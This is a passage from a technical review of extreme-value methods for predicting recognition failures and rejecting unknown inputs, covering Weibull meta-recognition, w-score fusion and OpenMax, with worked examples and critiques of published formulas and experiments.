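$$\text{false failure rate} = \frac{\text{right answers predicted wrong}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

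They call these the meta-recognition false accept rate and the meta-recognition miss detection rate. Raising $\delta$ lowers the first and raises the second. Plotting one against the other gives a curve for each method, and the equal error rate is the value at which the two rates are equal.

### The experiments

Scheirer and colleagues tested ten sets of scores. Four came from BSSR1, a NIST collection of ready-made biometric scores. Two face matchers produced one set each, and a fingerprint matcher produced one for the left index finger and one for the right. The researchers also matched face photographs from FERET using Elastic Bunch Graph Matching (EBGM), and photographs of objects under changing light from ALOI using local image features (SIFT). The other four sets came from applying four image-retrieval methods to Corel, a collection of 1,624 photographs in 50 classes.

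| Scores | Tests | Top answer right | Top answer wrong | Tail size (share of all scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSSR1, face matcher C | 517 | 462 | 55 | 75 (14.5%) |
| BSSR1, face matcher G | 517 | 436 | 81 | 75 (14.5%) |
| BSSR1, left index finger | 517 | 448 | 69 | 75 (14.5%) |
| BSSR1, right index finger | 517 | 481 | 36 | 75 (14.5%) |
| FERET, EBGM | 1,204 | 935 | 269 | 200 (17%) |
| ALOI, SIFT | 500 | 227 | 273 | 25 to 200 (5% to 40%) |
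| Corel, BIC | 1,624 | 1,360 | 264 | 25 (50%) |
| Corel, CCV | 1,624 | 1,189 | 435 | 25 (50%) |
| Corel, GCH | 1,624 | 1,163 | 461 | 25 (50%) |
| Corel, LCH | 1,624 | 1,116 | 508 | 25 (50%) |

On FERET, the test had an equal error rate of about 10%, against about 20% for a plain threshold on the top score. At 10%, the test misses about 27 of the 269 wrong answers and flags about 94 of the 935 right ones. About 3% of the answers it accepts are then wrong, compared with about 7% with the plain threshold and 22% when the system accepts everything. However, more than a quarter of the answers it flags are right.

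The plain threshold is a weak baseline because it ignores all scores except the first. Scheirer and colleagues also tried T-norm, which subtracts the mean of the non-match scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. T-norm adapts to each probe, as the Weibull test does, but does not model the tail. It outperformed the plain threshold but was worse than the Weibull test at every point on the curve. The comparison between T-norm and the Weibull test is therefore better evidence that modelling the tail helps.

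The FERET experiment favours the Weibull test, though, because the tail size of 200 was the best of those tried on the same data that produced its curve. FERET is also the only one of these datasets for which the paper plots the plain threshold and T-norm, so the other experiments show that the test can predict failures for fingerprints, objects and retrieved images, but not that it improves on simpler rules there. Some of these experiments are also small. The right index finger has only 36 failures, so one additional mistake changes the false success rate by almost 3 percentage points.

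If 200 FERET tail scores followed the fitted curve exactly, a threshold with an upper-tail probability of 1.9 in 100,000 would let through, on average, only one of the 269 failures. The recommended $\delta$ is nearly 2,000 times stricter. If this strictness helps in practice, real non-match scores probably extend further into the upper tail than the fitted curves predict. An engineer should therefore tune $\delta$ on data rather than treat it as the probability of avoiding a mistake.

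### What the choice of curve shows

Scheirer and colleagues compared the ordinary Weibull, the reversed Weibull and the full GEV on the two BSSR1 face matchers. The two Weibull forms gave similar results, and both outperformed the GEV. Scheirer and colleagues took this as support for their argument that bounded scores should be modeled with a Weibull.

In a patent application on the same method, *System and Apparatus for Failure Prediction and Fusion in Classification and Recognition*, Boult, Scheirer and Rocha (2011) note that the GEV needs more data for a robust fit because it has three parameters and their Weibull has two. The GEV includes the reversed Weibull as a special case, so it probably predicted worse because 74 scores are too few to estimate the additional parameter reliably.

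Boult and colleagues fitted the reversed form by choosing an upper bound $M$ and applying an ordinary Weibull to the differences $M - s$. For large similarities, the limit theorem supports only the reversed form, so the near-equal performance of the two forms counts against reading the experiment as confirming the theory. They also tried the generalised Pareto distribution, which has the firmest theoretical basis for values above a threshold, but the fits failed to converge on such short tails.

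### When half the scores are the tail

The theory concerns scores far out in the tail, but the experiments used 5% to 50% of all scores. Scheirer and colleagues found that the best tail size grows with the size of the gallery, but they give no formula for it.

The portfolio argument assumes that each fitted score is the best from its own independent group of classes. The average group size would then be the number of classes divided by the tail size. That is about seven people for BSSR1 and six for FERET. For ALOI, it falls from 20 objects with the smallest tail to 2.5 with the largest. For Corel, with 50 classes and a tail of 25, it is two. The theorem behind the argument describes the limit for large groups, so it offers little support for the fit when each score is the best of two.

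The threshold version of the theory does not justify the fit on Corel either, because the "tail" there begins around the median score. The fit also gives weight to all 24 remaining scores, so those near the middle of the distribution help determine the probability assigned to scores far above it. A Weibull is flexible and may still describe the upper half of a score list reasonably well, but that would be an empirical finding about those scores.

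Larger tails do have a practical benefit, because a fit to more values is less noisy. Matkowski, Chan and Kong (2019), in *A Study on Wrist Identification for Forensic Investigation*, compared tails containing half and a tenth of the scores, using 205 low-resolution wrist photographs from the internet and a gallery of 731 wrists. The larger tail did slightly better, although it is harder to justify by theory. With it, their system ranked the right wrist first for 51 photographs and in the top 15 for 104, compared with 50 and 96 for the smaller tail.

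### Choosing between recognisers

Matkowski and colleagues wanted to identify people in criminal investigations from photographs that hide the face but show a wrist. They built four recognisers by combining two ways of aligning the image with two kinds of classifier. For each photograph, their system fits a Weibull to each recogniser's scores, leaving out the top score, and computes $W(s_1)$. It then uses the whole ranking from the recogniser with the highest $W(s_1)$. This version of the test needs no $\delta$, because it only compares the recognisers by how much each one's top score stands out from its other scores.

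| Photographs | Number | Best single recogniser, right wrist first | Choice by Weibull test, right wrist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pose | 1,452 | 86.16% | 91.94% |
| Varied pose, light and focus | 135 | 36.36% | 38.64% |
| Internet | 205 | 22.93% | 24.88% |

The gain on standard photographs was 84 additional correct identifications. On each of the harder sets it was about three or four, too few to rule out luck. On both harder sets, the best single recogniser placed the correct wrist among the top 15 more often than the combined system did. The test examines only the first place, and Matkowski and colleagues point out that improvement further down the list isn't guaranteed. These comparisons are with individual recognisers, so it is unclear how much of the gain a simpler way of combining the four would have achieved.

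One of their photographs shows a masked rioter in Baltimore whose wrist occupies just 19 by 45 pixels. The four recognisers ranked the correct wrist fourth, eighth, first and third. The system ranked it eighth with a tail of half the gallery and first with a tail of one tenth. The recognisers produced the same scores both times, and the system copies the ranking of the recogniser it selects, so changing the tail size evidently changed the selection.

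### Adding the evidence with w-scores

Choosing one recogniser discards the evidence from the others. Adding their scores would use all of it, but a face matcher might score from 0 to 1 and a fingerprint matcher from 0 to 500, so the raw sum would mostly reflect the fingerprint score. Engineers therefore normalise the scores first. A common method, the z-score, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both of which describe the bulk of the scores.

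In *Robust Fusion* (2010), Scheirer and colleagues proposed the w-score, which applies the fitted Weibull to every class and not just the top one. For recogniser $j$ and class $c$ with raw score $v_{j,c}$,

$$w_{j,c} = W_j(v_{j,c}), \qquad f_c = \sum_j w_{j,c}$$

where $W_j$ is the Weibull fitted to the tail of recogniser $j$ for this input. The system names the class with the highest total $f_c$. Boult and colleagues also describe a variant that adds only those w-scores above a chosen threshold.

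Suppose Anna and Ben are the leading candidates at a checkpoint. The face matcher's Weibull fit has shape 2 and scale 0.1, and the fingerprint matcher's has shape 2 and scale 20.

| | Face, above the shift | Face w-score | Fingerprint, above the shift | Fingerprint w-score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.10 | 0.632 | 60 | 0.9999 | 1.632 |
| Ben | 0.12 | 0.763 | 15 | 0.430 | 1.193 |

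The face matcher slightly prefers Ben, but neither face score is unusual for a non-match. Anna's fingerprint score is, and it decides the result.

The w-score never exceeds 1, so a faulty recogniser cannot overwhelm the others with one huge number. The cap also makes very high scores hard to tell apart. The scores of 0.35 and 0.45 from the earlier example fall on opposite sides of the test's threshold, but their w-scores are 0.999995 and 0.999999998, which are practically identical in a sum. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic would round the w-score of any raw score above about 0.61 to exactly 1, so a system that compares several very strong matches should use the logarithm of the upper-tail probability.

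Boult and colleagues compared w-scores with z-scores on pairs of recognisers from BSSR1 and pairs of retrieval methods from Corel. Both normalisations improved on the single recognisers, and w-scores consistently did better than z-scores.

*Score Normalization in Multimodal Systems using Generalized Extreme Value Theory* reports that its later method had higher identification and verification rates than the w-score on all four test sets, by 0.14 to 12.4 percentage points. That method estimates its distribution from genuine scores, which compare people with their own enrolled records, so it uses labelled data that the w-score doesn't need.

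The w-score remained easy to adopt because its inventors stopped seeking patent protection and released *libMR*. This software library fits the Weibull to either high similarities or low distances and returns the w-scores.

### Learning the test from examples

A monitor can learn directly from labelled successes and failures when they are available, as the support vector machines of 2008 did. Boult and colleagues returned to that approach once they had the Weibull test to compare it with. They trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, using the gaps between the top scores, as before, and coefficients of the discrete cosine transform, which describe the sorted scores as a sum of waves.

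Raw scores did not work well as input. Boult and colleagues attribute this to non-match scores shifting from probe to probe. Gaps between scores avoid the problem because they stay the same if all the scores move up or down together.

The learned monitor derives one rule from hundreds of probes, whereas the Weibull test must estimate a new curve from a few dozen scores each time. But training the monitor requires examples of failures, which are scarce when a recogniser is good. The 517 BSSR1 probes contained so few that Boult and colleagues made artificial ones by deleting the top score from correctly recognised lists. This imitates a probe from someone who is not enrolled well enough, but in a real confusion between enrolled people, the match score is still somewhere in the list.

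To obtain more data, they also created "chimera" people by pairing one person's face scores with another's fingerprint scores. This gave them 6,000 training and 1,000 test samples, compared with 600 and 200 for the real BSSR1 people. ALOI provided 200 training and 180 test samples, and Corel provided 300 and 200.

A monitor using a single kind of feature was about as accurate as the Weibull test on the real BSSR1 people, and did better on Corel. Combining the decisions of several monitors, each trained on a different feature, gave the best results. Putting all the features into one vector equalled the best single feature but never clearly surpassed it. The choice of features still mattered, since the cosine coefficients were no better than chance on ALOI.

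Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2012) reported in *Learning for Meta-Recognition* that the learned monitor was more accurate than the Weibull test in all of their assessments. With fusion, it also clearly outperformed cohort models, which judge a score against those of similar enrolled people. The same group had invented the Weibull test, so it had no obvious reason to favour the learned monitor. On this evidence, the learned monitor is the better choice where labelled failures exist. The Weibull test still has the advantage with a new recogniser or a new gallery, for which no one has yet recorded failures.

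### Is dependence the reason learning wins?

Boult and colleagues attribute the gap to dependence between scores. All the scores in a list come from the same probe, so they tend to vary together. Their use of extreme value theory assumes the scores are independent, while a trained monitor can learn the dependence and use it.

They tested this idea on simulated scores, using 300 training and 200 test samples for the learned monitor and a tail of 50 scores for the Weibull test. The two approaches did about equally well when the scores were independent draws from two Gaussians, with a mean of 0.7 for matches and 0.2 for non-matches. The learned monitor did clearly better when the match and non-match distributions depended on each other.

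The simulation is less conclusive than it looks, because its version of strong dependence calculates one distribution's parameter from the other's, which does not make the individual draws dependent. The match scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and Boult and colleagues set that of the non-match scores to $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. With this wider spread, the highest of 50 non-matches would lie about 1.7 above their mean and would often outrank the match. A test for an unusually high match would perform poorly in that situation even with independent scores. In the weaker version, the non-match mean is itself a random draw, which would produce real dependence if all the scores of one probe shared it.

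The 2012 paper describes its explanation as partial. Part of the learned monitor's advantage may come from its labelled examples of how this particular recogniser fails, including failures unrelated to dependence. In a softmax network the dependence is built in, since raising one class's probability must lower the others, so the test does not apply directly to the classifiers that Bendale and Boult set out to monitor in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*.

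## OpenMax: fitting the tail inside a softmax network

OpenMax replaces the softmax layer of a trained network with one that can also classify an input as unknown. Bendale and Boult presented it in 2016, and *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) describes it as the first approach to open-set recognition built on a deep network. To fit OpenMax without retraining the network, an engineer passes the training images through it once more, measures how far each image's output is from the average output of its class, and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances in each class. When the output for a new input is unusually far from the average of its predicted class, OpenMax moves some of that class's score to an extra class for unknowns.

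### Confident answers to unknown inputs

A threshold on the top softmax probability catches an unknown input only if the network spreads its probability across the classes. Bendale and Boult found that this happens for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so one class can take nearly all of it because the others scored even lower.

Softmax can almost erase a clear difference between the logits of a familiar image and those of an unfamiliar one. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's top probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. An energy score, which uses the logits without normalising them, was 11.19 for the test image and 7.11 for the house number (with the sign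 reversed, so that higher means more familiar).

Fooling images were the more alarming case in 2016. They are patterns that mean nothing to people but are optimised until a network assigns them to a chosen class with near certainty. No threshold on the top probability will reject such an image without also rejecting most genuine ones. Adding an "other" class to the training data helps with unknowns that the engineer can anticipate, but nobody can collect examples of everything else.

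### Should the Weibull go on the softmax outputs?

Bendale and Boult considered and rejected the most direct way to use the 2011 test in a network, which is to set aside the top softmax probability and fit a Weibull to the next few. They called fitting the outputs "not meaningful with deep networks" because softmax deliberately renormalises the scores "to follow a logistic distribution". The wording is loose, since softmax outputs can have many different distributions, but the normalisation is a real problem. If a network with 1,000 classes gives its top class a probability of 0.99, the other 999 share the remaining 0.01, an average of about 0.00001 each. The top score will stand out from almost any curve fitted to the others, whether the image shows a wolf or a fooling pattern, so the test's result will mostly reflect the confidence it was supposed to check.

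Their other objection also applies to logits. Under a tail model of a class's scores, a high score counts as good evidence for the class, but a fooling image has a high score while lying far from the training data. Fitting each class's scores separately would therefore leave the accepted region unbounded.

Fitting one Weibull to the top softmax probabilities of all training images does not change the AUROC, because the fitted distribution function is increasing and so keeps the inputs in the same order. Only a fit that differs between classes or between inputs can improve the ranking.

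There is still a modest case for fitting an extreme-value distribution to the softmax probabilities themselves. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that the top probability ranks inputs fairly well, and a separate fit for each class might correct for classes whose probabilities tend to be high or low. A limited literature search found no published method that fits the probabilities this way, and therefore no results to test the idea.

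The methods most closely related to OpenMax don't require the class outputs to add up to 1. For example, *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) gives each class its own sigmoid output between 0 and 1. For each class, it fits one curve to the extreme outputs from that class's examples and another to the extreme outputs from other classes' examples. It uses these curves to estimate how likely an input is to be a positive example of the class and how likely it is not to be a negative one.

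MetaMax fits a Weibull distribution to logits. For each class, it takes the correctly classified training images, discards that class's logit from each, pools the remaining logits and fits the Weibull to the highest of them. Lyu and colleagues argue that this gives the fit far more data. In a network with 1,000 classes, each image supplies 999 non-match scores, compared with a single distance in OpenMax, although the 999 scores are not independent.

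With a DenseNet as the classifier, MetaMax had an AUROC of 0.997 on handwritten digits, 0.977 on house numbers and 0.938 on CIFAR-10, each with six known and four unknown classes. On the harder TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes out of 200, its AUROC was 0.846. OpenGAN, which trains an additional network to recognise unknowns, did better on all four datasets, with 0.907 on TinyImageNet. Lyu and colleagues report that MetaMax consistently outperformed OpenMax on F-measure. Their results suggest that a tail model of raw scores can work, despite Bendale and Boult's second objection, but they aren't evidence about the normalised probabilities.

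*Domain segmentation and adjustment for generalized zero-shot learning* (2020) also fits a Weibull distribution to distances from class centres, as Bendale and Boult did, but for a different problem. Its classifiers must also handle classes for which they have descriptions but no training images. The method uses distances because some images from those classes still got high softmax confidence after an adjustment to the training.

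OpenMax fits a Weibull distribution to the distances between activation vectors and class means, and only afterwards revises the input to the softmax function. It is often wrongly described as fitting the Weibull to a network's scores or to its softmax. In their review, Sagar and colleagues correctly list OpenMax as fitted to distances and an earlier method based on support vector machines as fitted to scores.

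### Measuring how far a class's images stray

Bendale and Boult call a network's logit vector its activation vector. They call the layer that produces it the penultimate layer, which can be confusing because they mean the layer just before softmax, not the deep features one layer earlier.

Bendale and Boult read the activation vector as a description of which classes are related to the input. A photograph of a great white shark should produce a high activation for that class, fairly high ones for tiger sharks, hammerheads and whales, and very low ones for birds and baseballs. They hypothesise that most classes have a consistent pattern like this, and that one average vector per class can capture it. Someone who builds a fooling image raises the activation of one class without adjusting those of related classes, so the image's vector is far from that class's average.

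Suppose a network classifies images as wolves, huskies or teapots, and its activations for wolf images average (9, 6, 1). A photograph with activations (8, 5, 2) has a softmax probability of 0.95 for wolf and is 1.7 from the wolf average. A fooling pattern with activations (9, −4, 1) has a probability of 0.9997, because its husky and teapot activations are so much lower than its wolf activation, but it is 10 away from the average. Softmax therefore ranks the pattern above the photograph as a wolf, even though the pattern is much farther from the wolf average.

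The calibration has four steps for each class $j$:

1. Pass the training images of class $j$ through the network and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. Average their activation vectors to get the mean activation vector $\mu_j$.
3. Compute the distance from each of these activation vectors to $\mu_j$.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the $\eta$ largest distances, which gives a shape $\kappa_j$, a scale $\lambda_j$ and a shift $\tau_j$.

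The tail size $\eta$ is the number of training images used in the fit. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the largest accepted distance from the mean, but OpenMax sets no such cut-off. The notes that Bendale and Boult released with their code give the example of an ImageNet class with 1,300 training images, of which the network classified 1,224 correctly. The fit uses the 20 that lie farthest from the mean.

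Those 20 distances are 1.6% of the total, whereas the 2011 experiments used 5% to 50% of the scores as the tail. The distances also come from 1,224 separate photographs, so they are much closer to independent draws than the scores of a single probe. Extreme value theory therefore justifies this fit better than the 2011 fits, although choosing a Weibull for large distances still needs an argument.

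The change of data also reverses the meaning of an outlier. In the 2011 test, a top score that did not fit the model of non-match scores indicated successful recognition. A network's training set contains hundreds of correctly recognised images per class, so Bendale and Boult model those instead. If an input does not fit a class's model, that counts towards rejecting it.

Bendale and Boult chose to let the Weibull probability adjust the scores continuously. They considered simpler ways of using the distance, but a single distance limit for all classes would not suit activation vectors, whose spread varies from class to class. A limit on each class's Weibull probability would be easy to implement, but the best limit depends on unknown inputs that nobody has seen yet.

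### Moving activation to an extra class

For a new input with activation vector $v$, let $d_i$ be its distance from the mean of class $i$, and let $W_i(d_i)$ be the fitted probability that one of the class's extreme images lies no farther out than that. A value near 1 means that the input would be an outlier even among the most distant images of the class. OpenMax proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the classes by activation and select the top $\alpha$.
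2. Give each selected class a rank weight $r_i$, which is largest for the top class and declines down the list. All other classes get $r_i = 0$.
3. Compute the share of its activation that each class keeps, $\omega_i = 1 - r_i W_i(d_i)$.
4. Replace each activation with $\hat v_i = \omega_i v_i$, and give the removed parts to the unknown class: $\hat v_0 = \sum_i (1-\omega_i)\, v_i$.
5. Apply the softmax function to all $N+1$ activations.
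6. Answer "unknown" if the unknown class has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

The last condition keeps the older safeguard of rejecting an input when its top probability is low. An image of an unfamiliar shark species may have an activation vector similar to that of a known shark, only weaker. The distance will not reveal that the species is unknown, but a low top probability still might.

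Suppose two networks each give an image the activations 8, 5 and 2, so that softmax assigns 0.950 to class 1. Both use $\alpha = 2$ with rank weights of 1 and 0.5. In the first network the images of class 1 cluster tightly around a distant mean, and the Weibull values for the top two classes are 0.9 and 0.6. Class 1 keeps a tenth of its activation and class 2 keeps $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$:

$$\hat v = (0.8,\ 3.5,\ 2), \qquad \hat v_0 = 7.2 + 1.5 = 8.7$$

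The total is still 15. After softmax, the unknown class has a probability of 0.993, so the system rejects the image.

In the second network the image is typical of class 1, and the Weibull values are 0.05 and 0.6. The revised activations are 7.6, 3.5 and 2, with 1.9 for the unknown class. Class 1 gets a probability of 0.977, up from the original 0.950, because class 2 lost more of its activation than class 1 did.

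Unlike most postprocessors, OpenMax can also change the label. If the Weibull values for the first two classes are 0.5 and 0, their activations become 4 and 5, the unknown class gets an activation of 4, and class 2 has the highest probability, 0.56. In an ImageNet example from Bendale and Boult, softmax correctly labelled a photograph of a police van with a probability of 0.65, but OpenMax labelled it an ambulance with a probability of 0.45.

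The unknown class collects activation from every revised class, so several runners-up can together outweigh the top class even when the input is typical of it. Take $\alpha = 10$, with rank weights falling from 1 to 0.1. Suppose the top class has an activation of 8 and a Weibull value of 0, while the next nine classes have activations of 3 and Weibull values of 1. The unknown class then receives $3 \times 4.5 = 13.5$, which exceeds 8, and the system rejects the input. High Weibull values for the runners-up are plausible, since a picture of a wolf should lie some distance from the average for teapots. Bendale and Boult expected the Weibull probability to be meaningful only for the first few ranks, and revising only $\alpha$ classes, with declining weights, limits the effect.

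### The printed formula

Anyone who implements OpenMax from the original article will find a different weight in the third step:

$$\omega_{s(i)} = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{\lVert x - \tau_{s(i)} \rVert}{\lambda_{s(i)}}\right)^{\kappa_{s(i)}}\right\}$$

Here $s(i)$ is the class ranked $i$th. The exponential is the Weibull survival term, the probability of lying *farther* out, but Bendale and Boult write in the text that they use the distribution function. The formula is the same in the conference proceedings version. It also oddly subtracts the shift $\tau$ from the input inside the norm, when $\tau$ should be subtracted from the distance between the input's activation vector and the class mean.

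Taken literally, the formula would make the system accept outliers and reject typical images, the opposite of what the method intends. With the example's rank weights, the first network's image, an outlier, would keep nine tenths of its top activation, and the system would accept it as class 1 with a probability of 0.95. The second network's image, which is typical, would keep only a twentieth, and the system would reject it, giving "unknown" a probability of 0.99.

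Later restatements use the distribution function. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) gives the weight as 1 minus the product of the rank factor and the Weibull distribution function of the distance, as in the steps above. *Advanced Vision Transformers and Open-Set Learning for Robust Mosquito Classification* (2024) also subtracts the distribution function from 1, but without a rank factor. The maintained implementation in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch* uses the unknown class's activation as its outlier score, which makes sense only if this activation grows as the input moves away from the means. The survival term is therefore almost certainly a misprint.

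A smaller problem is the rank factor $(\alpha - i)/\alpha$. If $i$ starts at 1, as printed, the last of the $\alpha$ classes gets a weight of 0 and the top class gets less than the full weight of 1. This makes little difference with $\alpha = 10$, where the top weight is 0.9, but with $\alpha = 2$ the weights are 0.5 and 0. The outlier in the example would then have revised activations of 4.4, 5 and 2 against 3.6 for "unknown", and the system would call it class 2. Starting $i$ at 0 gives the weights of 1 and 0.5 used above.

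### What goes wrong with negative activations

The fourth step assumes that removing part of an activation lowers it, which is true only when the activation is positive. If a class has an activation of −4 and keeps 70% of it, its activation rises to −2.8, and the unknown class receives the remaining −1.2, which lowers its total. Evidence that the input is an outlier then raises the known class's score relative to the unknown class's.

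To see how serious this can be, take the two networks from the example and subtract 9 from the constant term of every class in the final layer. All the activations drop by 9, on every image. Softmax ignores the common level, so each network's probabilities stay exactly as they were. The class means drop by 9 as well, so the Euclidean distances and the Weibull values also stay the same. OpenMax nevertheless gives different answers:

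| Image | Activations | Weibull values | Class 1 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 8, 5, 2 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.0004 | 0.993 |
| Typical | 8, 5, 2 | 0.05, 0.6 | 0.977 | 0.003 |
| Outlier, shifted network | −1, −4, −7 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.831 | 0.112 |
| Typical, shifted network | −1, −4, −7 | 0.05, 0.6 | 0.526 | 0.390 |

After the shift, the outlier is the more acceptable of the two. An image with Weibull values of 0 is even less acceptable. The unknown class keeps its starting activation of 0, which is higher than −1, so the system rejects the image with a probability of 0.72.

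Training with softmax does not determine the common level of the logits, yet OpenMax's output depends on it. The risk from negative activations is probably small when the system revises the top ten of 1,000 classes, since those ten are likely to be positive. In a network with only ten classes, $\alpha = 10$ covers every class, including the least likely ones. An engineer should check the signs of the revised activations before trusting the output. Subtracting each input's lowest activation from all its activations would remove the negative values and the dependence on the common level, but it would change how much activation goes to the unknown class, so the other settings would need retuning.

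### What the proof covers

Bendale and Boult wanted a formal guarantee of limited *open-space risk*, which is the risk of assigning inputs from *open space*, the region far from all training data, to known classes. Thresholded softmax doesn't limit this risk in activation space. If the largest activation keeps rising while the others stay fixed, its probability approaches 1, however far the activation vector is from the training data.

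A *compact abating probability* is a probability of class membership that declines as the input moves away from the known data, so thresholding it confines each class to a limited region. Bendale and Boult state as a theorem that a network with OpenMax is an open-set recognition function. They argue that the Weibull distribution function rises with distance from the class mean, so one can build a membership probability that falls with distance. OpenMax is a weighted, monotonic transformation of the Weibull probabilities. Two theorems from their earlier work on open-world recognition then imply that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" controls the open-space risk. According to Lyu and colleagues, that earlier work showed that weighted sums of compact abating probabilities can make the risk arbitrarily small.

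The misprint also affects the proof, where $1 - \omega_i$ is said to decrease with distance. That is true of the printed formula, but with the distribution function $1 - \omega_i$ increases and $\omega_i$ decreases. The theorem would be false under the printed formula, because far from every mean the exponential vanishes, each class keeps all of its activation, and OpenMax reduces to softmax with one additional logit of 0.

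Even with the right weight, the monotonic transformation step requires positive activations. Suppose the activation vector is $(-t, -4t, -7t)$, again with $\alpha = 2$ and rank weights of 1 and 0.5. As $t$ grows, the vector moves away from every class mean and the Weibull values approach 1. The revised activation of class 1 approaches 0, while that of the unknown class is about $-t - 2t = -3t$. The probability of class 1 therefore approaches 1, so the region that OpenMax assigns to class 1 is unbounded. Perhaps no real image produces such a vector, but the theorem does not exclude it.

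When the activations are positive, the guarantee covers only distances between activation vectors. Bendale and Boult chose to measure open space this way because pixel distances are a poor guide to what an image shows. However, a streetcar and a subway train can have nearly the same activation vector, and the theorem then allows the network to confuse them. The theorem also does not estimate the share of unknown inputs that the system will accept, and a bounded region can still be large enough to contain the activation vectors of most unknown images.

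### The ImageNet experiment

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a widely used pre-trained network with about 57.1% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet's 2012 competition. They assembled 80,000 test images:

- 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes;
- 15,000 images from about 360 categories that the organisers had used in 2010 and dropped by 2012;
- 15,000 fooling images, 15 for each known class, which Nguyen and colleagues had generated by artificial evolution or by gradient ascent on the pixels.

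The network processes ten crops of each image. Bendale and Boult computed a separate mean and Weibull fit for every class and crop, and averaged the ten sets of OpenMax probabilities before choosing the answer. They used a tail size of 20 and $\alpha = 10$.

OpenMax gave the right response to 3,450 more images than softmax with its best threshold, and to 9,847 more than the unmodified network. As shares of the 80,000 images, these are gains of 4.3 and 12.3 percentage points. If the base network gets 57.1% of the known images right and, having no way to reject, all the others wrong, the totals come out roughly as follows:

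| System | Right responses | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, accepting everything | 28,550 | 36% |
| Softmax with best threshold | 34,950 | 44% |
| OpenMax | 38,400 | 48% |

The larger of the two gains, which comes from adding a threshold, is the less informative because even a system that rejected every image would beat the unmodified network. It would get the 30,000 unknown and fooling images right, for an accuracy of 37.5%. The threshold accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement from the first row to the last, and the Weibull fits and the extra class add the remaining 4.3 points.

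Half of the images to be rejected were fooling images, and Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax rejects these far better than it rejects photographs of unknown objects. Few systems will receive as many fooling images as photographs of unfamiliar objects, so the gain in ordinary use could well be smaller. Henriksson and colleagues tested OpenMax on CIFAR-10 networks with photographs as the unknown inputs. They found its AUROC within 0.03 of the softmax baseline's in all six comparisons, and below it in one.

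Bendale and Boult's main measure was the F-measure, which combines the correct classifications $TP$ with two kinds of error:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

They count misclassified known images as $FP$ and accepted unknown or fooling images as $FN$. Most people would call an accepted unknown a false positive, but swapping the two doesn't change $F$. Correctly rejecting an image avoids an error but doesn't add a true positive. OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595. A 1-vs-set machine, an earlier open-set method based on linear classifiers, reached 0.407 when trained on the same activations. Distances from a mean evidently suit activation vectors better than linear boundaries do, at least on this network.

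### Tail size, number of classes and distance

Larger tails made OpenMax better at rejecting both fooling images and unknown objects, but with tail sizes above 20 it also rejected so many known images that the F-measure fell. This is probably because a larger tail includes images closer to the class mean, so the fitted curve starts to rise at a shorter distance and more inputs count as outliers. Tail size is therefore a statistical choice that also controls how strictly OpenMax rejects inputs. Bendale and Boult chose it based on performance on held-out data rather than how well the Weibull fit the distances.

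Revising only the top five classes gave a lower F-measure than revising ten, and revising more than ten made almost no difference. Bendale and Boult attribute the plateau to the very small activations of lower-ranked classes, which leave little to transfer. This explanation would not apply to a network whose lower-ranked activations are large and negative.

The experiment used a weighted combination of Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which measures only the angle between two vectors. Either distance alone performed slightly worse. Cosine distance undermines the proof, because multiplying an activation vector by ten leaves its angle to the class mean unchanged, so an input can move arbitrarily far away without increasing its cosine distance. The pytorch-ood implementation defaults to a Euclidean weight of 1, a tail size of 25 and $\alpha = 10$.

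### The images it gets wrong

Most of OpenMax's errors on real photographs involve close relatives of a known class. It labelled a subway train from the 2010 categories as a streetcar with a probability of 0.64, up from 0.52 under softmax. It also rejected a mushroom that softmax had correctly named with a probability of 0.9991. Bendale and Boult expect OpenMax to make errors on close relatives because one average per class does not capture fine differences.

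OpenMax was built to detect unknown classes, but it can also catch some errors on known ones. It often rejected validation images that the network had misclassified, especially those with several objects. One training photograph, labelled as an agama lizard, contained both an agama and a jeep. Its activation vector did not match the agama average, and the highest-scoring class was "jeep" with a probability of only 0.26. When Bendale and Boult cropped the photograph, OpenMax accepted one crop as a jeep and another as an agama. They did not measure how often OpenMax catches such errors.

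"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" suggests that future work give each class several means. A baseball on a desk and a baseball leaving a pitcher's hand appear with different surroundings, which activate different related classes, so the average of the two activation patterns may resemble neither.

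## Tail models fitted to margins, reconstruction errors and normalised logits

OpenMax compares each input with the average of a class, so it works only as well as that average represents the class. Other methods fit the tail model to other quantities, such as scores near a decision boundary, gaps between classes, image reconstruction errors, or logits normalised for the length of the feature vector. The quantity chosen determines which inputs count as outliers, and it often matters more than the distribution.

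### Scores near a decision boundary

Scheirer, Jain and Boult introduced the Weibull-calibrated support vector machine (W-SVM), which predates OpenMax, in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014). A support vector machine gives an input a higher decision score the more clearly it falls on the class's side of the learned boundary. Inputs are hard to classify where the lowest scores of members overlap with the highest scores of non-members. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* gives this overlap as the reason for modelling the tails, since the best threshold usually lies inside it.

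For each class, the W-SVM fits a Weibull distribution to the low scores of members and a reversed Weibull to the high scores of non-members. The first gives the probability that a score is high enough for a member, and the second gives the probability that it is too high for a non-member. The method multiplies the two probabilities and assigns the input to the class with the highest product, or rejects the input if that product is below a threshold.

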